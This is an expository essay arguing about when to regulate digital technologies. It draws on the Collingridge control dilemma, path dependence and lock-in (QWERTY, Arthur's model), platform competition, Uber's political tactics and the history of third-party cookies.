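# Regulating digital technologies early, before business models and user habits set

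## The timing problem in regulating new technology

Laws on a new technology often arrive after it has spread. Some critics of technology policy argue that digital products should be regulated earlier, while their makers are still choosing how to earn money and their users are still forming habits, because business models and habits become hard to change later. The legal scholar Gaia Bernstein argued along these lines about privacy in 2006, and critics now make the same case about AI chatbots and companions.

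A hypothetical messaging app has forty thousand users in its first year, and its founders have not decided whether to charge a monthly fee or sell advertising matched to what people write. A law against that kind of advertising would remove one of their options. Ten years later, the app has three hundred million users who have never paid for it, advertisers who plan their budgets around it, and shareholders who invested because of the advertising income. The same law would now threaten most of the firm's revenue, and the firm has the money and the motive to fight it.

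A product's monetisation model is the way it earns money, whether by subscription, advertising or in-app purchases. Hardening is the process by which that model becomes hard for its owner or a regulator to change. The window of opportunity is the period in which people can still easily change a product's design and monetisation model.

### The control dilemma

The problem of when to regulate a technology predates software. Its best-known form is the control dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, when people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

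*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why this knowledge is lacking. A young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only once firms have deployed it at scale and people have arranged their lives around it. Its benefits are mostly concrete, immediate and expected, and go to identifiable buyers, while its harms are more often diffuse, delayed and unexpected, and fall on people collectively. An early assessment is therefore likely to make a new product look better than it is. Politics can make this worse. The article discusses Collingridge alongside an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries and similar resources. Nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can bear, and political pressure pushes governments to allow the larger catch when in doubt.

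Regulators lose power over a technology as it becomes entrenched, Collingridge's term for the state in which other products, firms and people depend on a technology, so that changing it disrupts them too. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. To control anything, regulators need technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Entrenchment weakens political support most directly, because by then the technology has backers with an interest in its survival. Collingridge measured the problem by "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken.

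Technologies also become harder to change in ways less obvious than lobbying. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's "hedging circle", which he found in energy planning. To be safe, planners assume generous growth in demand and build power stations to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. Demand then grows as forecast, so the case for the next power station rests partly on the effects of the last one. Competition can also narrow choice, when rival firms or nations all race to perfect one version of a technology and nobody explores another. Collingridge also blamed dogmatism, by which he meant the many ways that interests behind an established technology escape criticism, often with the help of experts they pay.

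History shows that the dilemma does not always prevent control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits the United States and other industrial democracies with remarkable success in reducing pollution and limiting the dangers of new technologies. Regulators began to clean up cars, for example, after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. The article qualifies this record in two ways that matter for digital products. Late regulation counts as a success only where the damage done in the meantime is reversible. The easiest successes also involved known physical flows, such as the pollutants from burning fuel, which scientists could trace even when the machine was new. The article counts risks that depend strongly on how people respond to an innovation among the harder cases, and digital products whose effects depend on users' habits and attention look much more like these.

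### How designs settle

Collingridge explained why late attempts to control a technology fail. Sociologists and historians of technology have looked more closely at how a design stops changing. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Pinch and Bijker use "closure" to mean the end of a dispute over a design. The design stabilises, and its problems "disappear" in the sense that the groups concerned come to regard them as solved, whether or not they are.

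Pinch and Bijker's main case is the bicycle. Promoters of the air-filled tyre first offered it as a cure for vibration. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public laughed at how it looked, and sporting cyclists on high-wheeled machines did not think vibration was a problem. Then riders took the tyre to the racing track, where it outpaced all rivals. Sporting cyclists and the public came to accept it as a way to go as fast as possible, which was not the purpose its promoters had had in mind. Pinch and Bijker insist that this outcome was not inevitable, since people could have denied that speed was the point of a bicycle, or that a race track was a fair test of it.

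Closure can also come about through talk alone. The makers of a bicycle called the Facile advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. This kind of closure is the troubling one for a regulator, because people can stop discussing a hazard while it is still causing injuries, and anyone who wants a rule must first persuade the public to reopen a question that it thinks closed. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, criticize Pinch and Bijker for writing as though every group with a stake takes part on equal terms. Some groups have far more power than others and some take no part at all, so a settled design may reflect the wishes of those who were involved when it settled.

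The historian Thomas Hughes studied technology on a larger scale, in systems of electric light and power. He counted utility managers, engineering schools, investment banks, regulators and public opinion as parts of these systems, along with dynamos and high-voltage lines. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) recounts an important idea from his 1983 book *Networks of Power*, technological momentum. People can direct a system while it is young, but as it grows, money, skills and institutions accumulate around one way of doing things, and the system becomes harder to change. In a mid-1980s interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes gave the large American car as an example. Its makers had designed it for the cheap energy of the 1930s, and Hughes said Americans kept driving it for decades after conditions had changed.

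Hughes's account of London in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991) shows how much a law can do before a system gains momentum. From 1882, Parliament passed a series of acts that confined electricity supply to local government boundaries. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies, while Chicago had consolidated its supply into a single system. The cause was the law, not British science or engineering, and the Institution of Electrical Engineers complained of boundaries "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". Londoners paid high prices and used little electricity. Hughes thought the British were defending local institutions they valued, so he did not treat the episode as plain folly.

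Closure and momentum both differ from technological determinism, the view that technology follows a fixed course and society adapts to the results. For a determinist, the timing of a law hardly matters because no law will change that course. Pinch and Bijker deny that such a course exists. In their account, the bicycle might have turned out differently if other groups had been involved in the dispute, or if the test had been something other than the race track. Hughes accepts that a large system can come to look unstoppable, but he attributes this to its growth, which leaves room for choice beforehand. Most researchers have moved away from determinism, as the essay *Momentum* explains, but it still has influence outside universities. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and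 Michael Thad Allen that the belief itself has consequences when powerful people hold it. One plausible consequence is that legislators who think technology's course is fixed will see no reason to hurry.

### What counts as early

As Liebert and Schmidt point out, Collingridge was not very specific about "early" and "late", and this vagueness matters to anyone drafting a law. A technology's age in years is a poor guide. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993) describes how the safety bicycle took nineteen years to settle into its familiar form, with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres, so a law on bicycle design in the fifteenth year would still have been early. If an app fixes its design and source of income within eighteen months of launch, a law in its third year is late.

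A product's age matters less than how many people, firms and other products depend on it, and whether its monetisation model and typical uses are still changing. An early rule is a binding rule that lawmakers adopt while that model and those uses are still changing, however old the product is.

A technology usually becomes more settled as it spreads, but not always. A free product may have a vast public and no firm plan for making money, so its monetisation model is still easy to change even though many of its users' habits are not. Closure can also be undone. Klein and Kleinman cite Rosen's explanation of how flexible production systems, which emerged in the mid-1970s, led to the continuous redesign of mountain bikes, long after the design of the safety bicycle had seemed finished. A window of opportunity that has shut may therefore open again, though a regulator would be unwise to count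 on it. In practice, closure is also far easier to recognise afterwards than at the time.

An early rule may leave a product on sale and forbid a single practice, such as advertising based on private messages, whereas a ban takes the product off the market. Unlike a forecast or a voluntary code, an early rule is binding. A firm can drop a voluntary code, even one it signed early, when its plans for making money change. Governments have tried to regulate on the basis of forecasts, through formal technology assessments and environmental impact assessments, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that these have rarely guided decisions in advance. Many became procedural requirements. An early rule need not rest on such an ambitious forecast, since a lawmaker can object to a practice without knowing everything the product will become.

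### The argument in five premises

The control dilemma by itself favours neither early nor late action, since ignorance is a reason to wait and entrenchment is a reason to hurry. Collingridge himself devoted much of his work to a different remedy, choosing technologies and decisions whose mistakes people can correct quickly and cheaply. The case for early rules on digital products therefore adds five premises to the dilemma.

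1. **Monetisation models harden.** A firm that lives by advertising hires, builds and raises money for advertising. Each year of this makes another model more expensive to adopt, and gives the firm more reason to resist a regulator who demands one.
2. **Habit and switching costs tie users to products.** A switching cost is what a user or firm loses in money, time, data or contacts by changing to another product. Once these ties are strong, users stay even with a product they dislike, and a rule that disrupts the product disrupts them too.
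3. **Practices come to seem normal, which weakens support for rules.** Normalisation is the process by which people come to accept as ordinary a practice that they once found objectionable. A legislator who waits may find that the public no longer sees anything to fix.
4. **Regulators can know enough early to choose a useful rule.** They need not foresee every effect of a product. They do need enough evidence, from the product itself or from similar ones, to pick a rule that is likely to do more good than harm.
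5. **Waiting costs more than a mistaken early rule.** The costs of waiting include the harm that occurs in the meantime and the higher price of a later correction. The costs of a mistaken rule include useful products that never appear and the trouble of repealing or mending the rule.

The argument does not need every premise to hold. Hardening, user ties and normalisation are separate reasons why regulators' power shrinks with time, so if one of them fails for a given product, the other two may still make delay harmful. The premise about knowledge has no such substitute, because a regulator who cannot tell a useful rule from a harmful one gains nothing by acting sooner. The comparison of harms is just as necessary, and its result can vary between rules for the same product. A mistaken rule requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine would risk much less than a mistaken rule forbidding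 its maker to sell advertising.

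## Path dependence and lock-in

Economists have studied more precisely than Collingridge or Hughes how technologies become hard to change, and they disagree about how often this does harm. Their basic concept is path dependence, which means that today's options depend on earlier choices, including small or accidental ones. In the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* (2008), the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives the example of railway track. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, because the engineer George Stephenson had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. He used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. A rival team for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers today would choose a wider track if they could start afresh, but they do not think the gain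 is worth the cost of conversion.

Two forces keep the old track width in place. One is a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A railway gains from sharing its width with neighbouring lines because trains can run straight through. The other is the switching cost, here the price of new track and wheels. Together they can produce lock-in, a strong form of path dependence in which users or firms stay with one option even when another would serve them better.

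Switching costs, network effects and path dependence can each occur alone. Someone with ten years of photographs in an online album faces a switching cost even if nobody else uses the service. A messaging app has a network effect, but it doesn't lock people in if they are happy to keep two apps on the same phone. Path dependence can arise without a network effect, as when a factory keeps an old machine because it has already paid for it, though this kind of path dependence ends when the machine wears out.

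### Arthur's model

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a market in which chance determines which technology wins. A later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), became one of the most cited papers on the subject.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but both options become more valuable to everyone as more people choose them, for example because wide use leads to improvements. Buyers cannot wait, so each takes whichever option is worth more to them when they arrive, and keeps it for good. Nobody owns A or B, so no firm can cut its price to attract buyers.

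Suppose A-lovers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, B-lovers value B at 10 and A at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first, everyone follows their own taste. But if A has 50 adopters and B has 20, the next B-lover values A at 8 + 5 = 13 and B at 10 + 2 = 12, and chooses A. A B-lover is indifferent when A leads by exactly 20 adopters. Once the lead is larger than that, everyone chooses A, and its lead grows with each new buyer.

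A government that wanted to revive B would then have to pay people to choose it, and the price would keep rising.

| A's lead over B | Payment needed to win the next B-lover for B | Payment needed to win the next A-lover for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | more than 2 |
| 40 | more than 2 | more than 6 |
| 100 | more than 8 | more than 12 |

A much smaller payment can decide the outcome if it starts early. Until one side is more than 20 ahead, each new buyer is equally likely to choose A or B, so the two start with equal chances of winning. If the government pays 1 to everyone who chooses B, starting with the first buyer, B's chance of winning rises from one in two to about three in four. The payments can stop once B is more than 20 ahead. If the same payments begin when A leads by 40, they change nothing. Without payments, one side takes about 440 buyers on average to get more than 20 ahead,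 so in a market of a million people almost everyone arrives after the winner is settled.

Path dependence provides the clearest theoretical support for acting early. Arthur concluded that a government that clearly favours one technology should "tilt" the process towards it at the outset, because events influence the result only at certain times. The timing of a policy matters little where a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, because the effects of early chance events average out.

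Lock-in also depends on how strong the network effect is compared with differences in taste. *Competing Technologies* (2010), a simulation study of Arthur's model, halved the gain from each earlier adopter and found that the market often did not lock in among 10,000 adopters. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption eventually run out. Regulators therefore cannot assume that every new digital market will end up with a single winner.

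The model also gives no reason to support B over A. In the example they are equally good, and whichever wins, half the public ends up with its second choice. Puffert describes another version in which all buyers are alike and one technology is better in the long run. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. B would be the better technology after 30 adoptions, and after 90 it would be worth 31 against A's 19. But the first buyer chooses A, the next has even more reason to do the same, and nobody ever adopts B. A government could greatly help these buyers by supporting B, but it would have to know, before anyone had adopted B, how it would perform after dozens of adoptions. Arthur recognised this difficulty, citing the controversy over subsidies for solar energy, and warned that exploring many unknown technologies is also costly.

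### The QWERTY keyboard

A short 1985 article by the economist Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. The QWERTY layout was designed partly to stop the keys from jamming on an early typewriter whose design soon went out of use. In David's account, QWERTY survived because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists who knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices used it. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a rival layout in 1932, too late to displace QWERTY. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard worked so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days.

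In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this story in *The Fable of the Keys*, which reported "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. Lewin's sympathetic review, *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001), summarizes their objections. The Navy study had serious flaws in its method, and Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, may well have helped to run it. In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful experiment for the US government and concluded that retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard would never pay for itself.

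Later estimates of Dvorak's advantage are modest. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put it at 2 to 6 per cent at most, while the design expert Donald Norman put it at about 10 per cent. Puffert, who defends the idea of path dependence, accepts that the cost of changing keyboards would probably exceed the benefit.

The critics were less successful in challenging David's explanation of how QWERTY won. Puffert points out that they never answered the argument about typing schools. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but offered no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. According to Lewin, David later said he meant the article as an illustration, not an accurate historical record. Lewin finds this hard to reconcile with the article's opening, which quotes Cicero's demand that historians tell true stories.

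The standard keyboard layout may well have won through accidents of timing, but it seems to have done typists little harm. To show that delaying regulation is dangerous, one needs an example in which the lasting choice did more harm.

### When lock-in is a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), divide path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when someone happens to part their hair on the left and does so for life. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when they made it. In the third, the market did not adopt a better option, even though people knew of it or could have found out about it, and adopting it would have been worth the expense. Only the third degree is an avoidable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that anyone has found a real example.

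They think such mistakes are rare because someone can usually profit by preventing them. In Arthur's second example, where B is better in the long run, a firm that owned B could pay the first buyer slightly more than 6 to choose it over A, and pay each later buyer a little less as B improves. If A had no adopters and no owner to compete, payments totaling about 63 would make B as attractive as A after 20 buyers. B would then take the market without further payments, and its owner could recover the money by charging later buyers more. Weyl and White, in *Let the Right “One” Win*, argue that real platforms often attract users first and earn from them later, which greatly reduces the risk of lock-in to a bad one. They worry more that users will be scattered across too many platforms.

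This argument applies well to digital products, which nearly always have owners. But an owner's profit depends on what users and advertisers will pay, so owners have little financial reason to prevent harms that users do not notice or that fall on other people. A firm may win users for a better but little-known product and still earn its money in a way that a regulator has good reason to forbid.

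The three degrees also imply that anyone who blames present harm on late regulation needs evidence that someone knew of the harm, or could have discovered it, while the product was still easy to change. If nobody could have known that the chosen path was worse, an early regulator would have been as ignorant as everyone else and might have banned the better option.

Supporters of path dependence reply that this test misses much of what matters. David argued that the idea of third-degree path dependence does not hold up to scrutiny, and that the critics had misunderstood the dispute. Puffert says the important cases usually involve poor foresight, so it is no objection that nobody could have corrected them at the time. David had already suggested in 1987 that markets may lock in too quickly, before anyone knows what the options are worth. If so, a rule that slows lock-in could be useful even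 when the regulator does not know which option is best. Puffert adds that the three degrees do not account for who wins and loses, although an outcome that suits one firm may ruin another.

In Puffert's strongest example, British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking the wagons in 1915. The historian Peter Scott calculated that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of those wagons had gone. The law also obliged the railways to carry these wagons at set rates or compensate their owners, and such rules can be as hard to change as technologies. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries.

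In this case, people knew about a costly problem for decades and did not fix it. Puffert does not call it third-degree path dependence, because Scott did not ask whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the law and the ownership of the wagons. The case is still much better evidence than QWERTY that lock-in can be expensive.

### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can rerun a small artificial market with a different product in the lead, which historians cannot do with the typewriter market. *The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) did this with two platforms, one clearly better than the other. According to a summary by HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong, eighty participants played in groups of four. Each contest lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five, and participants could choose between the two in every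 period after that.

Each group contained two pairs, like two buyers and two sellers. Participants earned more when both members of the other pair joined their platform, and less when their own partner did, since partners competed for the same trade. In one version, each participant earned 9 points per period after the access fee if all four used the better platform, and 7 if all four used the worse one. Participants might all be unwilling to move first, because anyone who moved alone would have no one to trade with.

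In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), Hossain and Morgan report that their subjects "never got stuck on the inferior platform" in sixty contests. When the better platform arrived late and cost more to join, it reached 90 per cent of the market in only four periods. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) again found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when platforms differed mainly in quality.

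Heggedal and Helland (2014) showed in *Platform Selection in the Lab* that this success is fragile. They recruited 108 students in Norway and first repeated the 2009 experiment, with much the same result. In other sessions, they raised a single payoff from 13 points to 24. A participant earned it by joining the worse platform with both members of the other pair but without their own partner. The better platform's share then stayed below 30 per cent for the last ten periods, although in theory the change should have made no difference, because it did not alter anyone's best response to what the others were doing. The chance of a large monopoly profit seems to have kept drawing people back to the worse platform.

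Giving the worse platform a head start also lowered the probability that a participant would choose the better one, by 9 percentage points with the original payoffs and by 11 with the larger prize, though the first estimate is less certain. Yet the groups with the larger prize did not settle on either platform. In their final contest, participants changed platform between one period and the next 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland therefore say that these failures are not QWERTY outcomes, in which a group gets stuck on a worse platform.

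These experiments are good evidence that a network effect and a head start are not enough to trap people. But the participants could see what each platform was worth, had only three other people to coordinate with, and could move without losing anything they had built up. Someone leaving a social network may have to persuade hundreds of friends to follow and abandon years of messages. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* argues that earlier studies rejected lock-in because they left out status quo bias, people's tendency to prefer what they already have. The laboratory results are weak evidence about products whose users have strong habits or a lot to lose by moving.

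### Turnover among digital platforms

Social networks seem especially likely to lock users in, since people join them to reach one another, but the evidence that they do is mixed. The BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?* asks whether having all your friends on Facebook's apps keeps you there as firmly as training keeps a typist on qwerty.

Myspace was the leading American social network in the mid-2000s, and News Corporation bought its parent company for $580 million in 2005. Facebook had overtaken Myspace in the United States by 2009, and News Corporation sold Myspace in 2011 for a reported $35 million. Network effects can speed up such a decline, because each person who leaves makes the site less useful to the friends who remain.

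When TikTok entered the American market in 2018, Facebook and Instagram already had enormous numbers of users. But TikTok mostly shows people videos by strangers, chosen by a recommendation system, so a new user can enjoy it without persuading friends to join. Facebook's head start in mapping friendships therefore gave it little protection against TikTok.

This change helped decide a major American competition case. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now called Meta, alleging that it had bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014 to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking". Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. Steptoe's *Musings on Meta* explains that he found the FTC had not shown that such a separate market existed. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had come to offer nearly identical features,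 and people treated TikTok and YouTube as alternatives to Meta's apps. Kellogg Hansen (2025), the law firm that represented Meta, reports that the court relied partly on evidence that many people moved to rival platforms when they lost access to an app, during service outages and after India banned TikTok.

The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026. In a brief filed in May, it argued that it needed to prove only that Meta had a monopoly when the case was filed (MediaPost, *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*). Observers expected the ruling to be difficult to overturn (quoted in Koenig, 2026, *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit*).

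The ruling is strong evidence that a leading platform is not guaranteed to keep its users' time, but weaker evidence that regulators lose nothing by waiting. The court had to decide whether Meta held a monopoly, not whether users would have been better off if regulators had blocked the purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Facebook also has not collapsed as Myspace did, since many people use TikTok alongside Meta's apps.

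Myspace, Facebook and TikTok all earned their money by offering free accounts and selling advertising. Competition let users who disliked one platform switch to another, but it helped much less for those who objected to the advertising.

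## How ways of making money become hard to change

Advertising has outlasted individual platforms, which fits the first premise of the case for early rules, that monetisation models become hard to change. Several things could cause this: a firm spends money on systems and staff that suit only one model, other firms come to depend on that model, users get used to paying nothing, and the firm gains enough political power to defend it.

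### Investment, dependent firms and free products

An advertising business needs software that records what people look at, auctions that sell ad space, and staff who know the advertisers. A subscription business needs little of this. Suppose either system costs $50 million to build and that, after running costs, advertising would earn $22 million a year and subscriptions $20 million. Before the firm has built anything, a tax of just over $2 million a year on advertising would make subscriptions the better choice. Once it has built the advertising system, it would have to spend another $50 million to switch. Spread over ten years, ignoring interest, that adds $5 million a year, so the tax would have to exceed $7 million a year to make switching worthwhile.

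The firm in this example has a financial reason to keep relying on advertising. It cannot recover the money it spent on its advertising systems, and switching to subscriptions would mean spending the same amount again. This obstacle shrinks once the advertising systems need replacing anyway, as it would with an old factory machine.

Other firms' investments are harder to deal with. A local newspaper that sells its online space through an advertising network may have had no say in the network's methods, yet a ban on those methods would cut its income. Such firms also make good allies for companies that oppose restrictions, because a bakery that finds its customers through cheap targeted advertising attracts more sympathy than Facebook does. In December 2020 Facebook bought full-page newspaper advertisements presenting itself as the defender of small businesses against Apple, which was about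 to limit tracking on iPhones.

Users' expectations also favour advertising. According to *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, advertising came to pay for the internet largely by accident. When businesses first moved online, people had no easy way to pay a few cents for a web page. They were also used to free access and would not accept subscriptions.

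Experiments suggest that making a product free attracts people more than the size of the price cut would explain. Shampanier, Mazar and Ariely (2007), in *Zero as a Special Price*, sold chocolates to passers-by, who could take only one. When a Lindt truffle cost 15 cents and a Hershey's Kiss cost 1 cent, about 73 per cent of buyers chose the truffle. The experimenters then cut both prices by a cent, which made the Kiss free. Only 31 per cent chose the truffle, although it still cost 14 cents more. Free chocolate had a similar effect in a cafeteria where the cashier added the price to the customer's bill, so the trouble of finding a coin does not explain the result.

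These experiments explain why a free app has an advantage over one that charges even a little. They do not explain why charging would become harder over time, because the free chocolate attracted people immediately and the experiments do not show that people become less willing to pay as years pass. Competition is a more plausible obstacle. A firm that starts charging while its rivals remain free will lose users to them, and it will face more such rivals in a mature market than in a new one. A rule that bound all the firms at once would remove much of this disadvantage.

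### Political defence

Some firms enter a business in which changing the law is an important part of the plan, a strategy that Barry and Pollman (2016) call "regulatory entrepreneurship". These firms often start operating in a legal grey area without asking permission, grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond, and then call on their users for political support.

Uber is their main example. Most American cities limited the number of taxis and fixed their fares, so the legality of Uber's ride-hailing app was doubtful in many places, but Uber opened anyway. It sometimes subsidized fares, which brought it customers who would complain if a politician took the service away. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop, Uber hired lobbyists and sent its users the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds of them wrote to him, and within 48 hours the state's transport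 secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In Illinois, 25,000 people signed a petition against a restrictive bill in the first hour, and the governor later vetoed the bill.

In 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to limit Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan. The city adopted a cap in August 2018, but by then, according to the city, the number of vehicles for hire had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, so the cap preserved a much larger fleet than the mayor had wanted.

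Barry and Pollman point out that a law can survive because a few people gain a lot from it while everyone else loses a little. Taxi licensing arguably worked this way, and Uber gave passengers an easy way to object, so its victories were not simply a triumph of money over the public interest. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) treats campaigns like Uber's as a neglected source of democratic feedback. Barry and Pollman are warier, because a firm will mobilise its users only for changes that suit the firm.

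The Uber example is also an imperfect guide to how companies' ways of making money become hard to change. New Yorkers wrote to City Hall to keep a service they liked, and Uber's share of each fare was not the issue. Fewer people would write to defend targeted advertising for its own sake, but a firm can overcome this by persuading users that they would lose the free service along with the advertising.

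### Advertising based on web tracking

Early web servers treated each request as unrelated to earlier ones, so an online shop could not easily keep track of what a customer had put in the basket. *HTTP Cookies* (Kristol, 2001) describes the solution that the software company Netscape built into its browser in September 1994. A website sends the browser a small piece of text, called a cookie, and the browser returns it on each later visit.

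A web page can contain an image, such as an advertisement, from another company's server, and that company can set a cookie too. If it supplies advertisements to a thousand sites, it can recognise the same browser on all of them and build a list of the pages its user has visited. *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* gives the example of DoubleClick, an advertising company whose banners on the sports site ESPN placed a cookie on the visitor's computer. Engineers call this a third-party cookie, because neither the visitor nor ESPN set it.

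In February 1996 a small group was drafting a cookie standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that sets technical standards for the internet. One of them, Koen Holtman, had worked out that third-party cookies could in theory be used to profile people, and he persuaded the others that Europeans at least would object. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes a recollection from the group that they were "only dimly aware" of advertising networks at the time. In the standard it published in February 1997, the IETF told browser makers to reject third-party cookies unless the user chose to accept them.

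While the engineers were deliberating, advertising networks had grown up, many of them with business models that relied on third-party cookies, and they protested strongly. The engineers replied that the standard threatened only one way of selling advertisements. A network could still show an advertisement to someone it could not track, though it could not match the advertisement as closely to that person. The dispute continued, and a revised standard with much the same privacy provisions did not appear until October 2000.

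The cookie standard was not binding, and browser makers left third-party cookies switched on. Kristol explained that the browser makers' paying customers were firms that profited directly or indirectly from tracking, not the people who used the browsers. He also cites a study of more than a billion page views in which users rejected fewer than 1 per cent of cookies. Many users did not know that cookies existed, and those who refused all cookies could not use most shopping sites.

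This history supports the case for early rules in one important respect. The engineers had identified the problem and a simple remedy when most of the industry that would oppose that remedy did not yet exist. They lacked only the power to make browser makers comply.

The US government had the power to regulate online commerce early and chose not to use it. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which stated that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. On privacy, the administration supported self-regulation and promised to reconsider if it failed.

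DoubleClick tested this policy in June 1999, when it announced that it would buy Abacus Direct, which had records of tens of millions of American households' catalogue purchases. DoubleClick had always said that its profiles were anonymous, but it could now attach names and addresses to them. Press reports in January 2000 caused an outcry, and the FTC opened an investigation. That March, DoubleClick's chief executive called the plan a mistake and shelved it until government and industry had agreed on privacy standards, but the company continued its ordinary tracking. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by users in 2001, partly because the websites had consented to DoubleClick's access, and a settlement with ten states in 2002 dealt mainly with disclosure.

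In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a privacy law. It had checked a random sample of busy commercial websites for four basic protections: notice, choice, access to one's own data, and security. Only 20 per cent provided all four at least in part. In July the FTC called for legislation again, this time on online profiling, while praising the advertising networks' new code of conduct. But in October 2001 its new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for a new law, and Congress did not pass one. US internet advertising revenue grew from about $8 billion a year at that time to about $259 billion in 2024, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association.

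Even Google has struggled to end the practice. In January 2020 the company, which had bought DoubleClick in 2008, announced that Chrome, the world's most popular browser, would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox were already blocking many of them. Publishers and advertising firms complained that the change would strengthen Google, which had plenty of its own data, and Britain's competition authority took up their concerns. Google postponed the change several times and abandoned it in July 2024. Its motives were mixed, since it also earns money from advertising on other companies' sites. But the episode shows how firms that depend on a practice can help preserve it, even when the company in control has said it wants to stop.

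### Bernstein's account of internet privacy

In *When New Technologies Are Still New*, Bernstein (2006) used this history to ask when timing matters most. Ten years after companies began collecting personal information online, American law had barely restricted them, self-regulation had failed, and websites were using more cookies and other tracking tools than before. Bernstein argued that three features of the internet made these practices entrenched so quickly.

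1. **Critical mass.** Because of network effects, a communication technology spreads faster once enough people have joined, and becomes too costly to give up. Bernstein dates this point to 1990, when the internet had four million users. Tracking tools arrived during the rapid growth that followed and spread with it. By 2000 few people could protest by going offline.
2. **Decentralised spread.** Nobody had to approve changes to the web, so any company could add tracking to its own pages. For the same reason, no central authority could order all the companies to stop.
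3. **Concealed monitoring.** People could not see cookies at work, and even those who knew about them did not feel watched. They therefore made little use of privacy tools, and left the design of the web to companies that wanted their data.

These features made it hard for any one company to change. A website that stopped collecting data would lose advertising to its competitors. Because profiling companies combined information from many sites, each site also had a reason to want the others to keep collecting data, and to hide the practice in case it provoked public anger or lawsuits. Many sites blocked individual users who rejected cookies.

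Bernstein drew on the ideas of path dependence and closure to argue that such arrangements become harder to change, and added that laws work less well when they contradict established social norms. But she wrote that her goal was "not to advocate early social shaping across the board". She used "social shaping" to mean regulation and design, and preferred it to "intervention", which implies that a technology has a natural course. She did not claim that early action was always best where all three features were present, or that it was needed only there. She thought lawmakers should treat the features as a warning that they may have fewer options later. She also thought that designing privacy into a product at the start was more effective than offering users a tool afterwards.

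Bernstein's main evidence that early action matters is the difference between the treatment of children and adults, though she noted that more research was needed. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998, and from April 2000 websites needed a parent's consent to collect personal information from children under 13. Early surveys found that sites were collecting less of it. The comparison is suggestive, but children were also a small part of the advertising market, and protecting them was much more popular than restricting advertising to adults.

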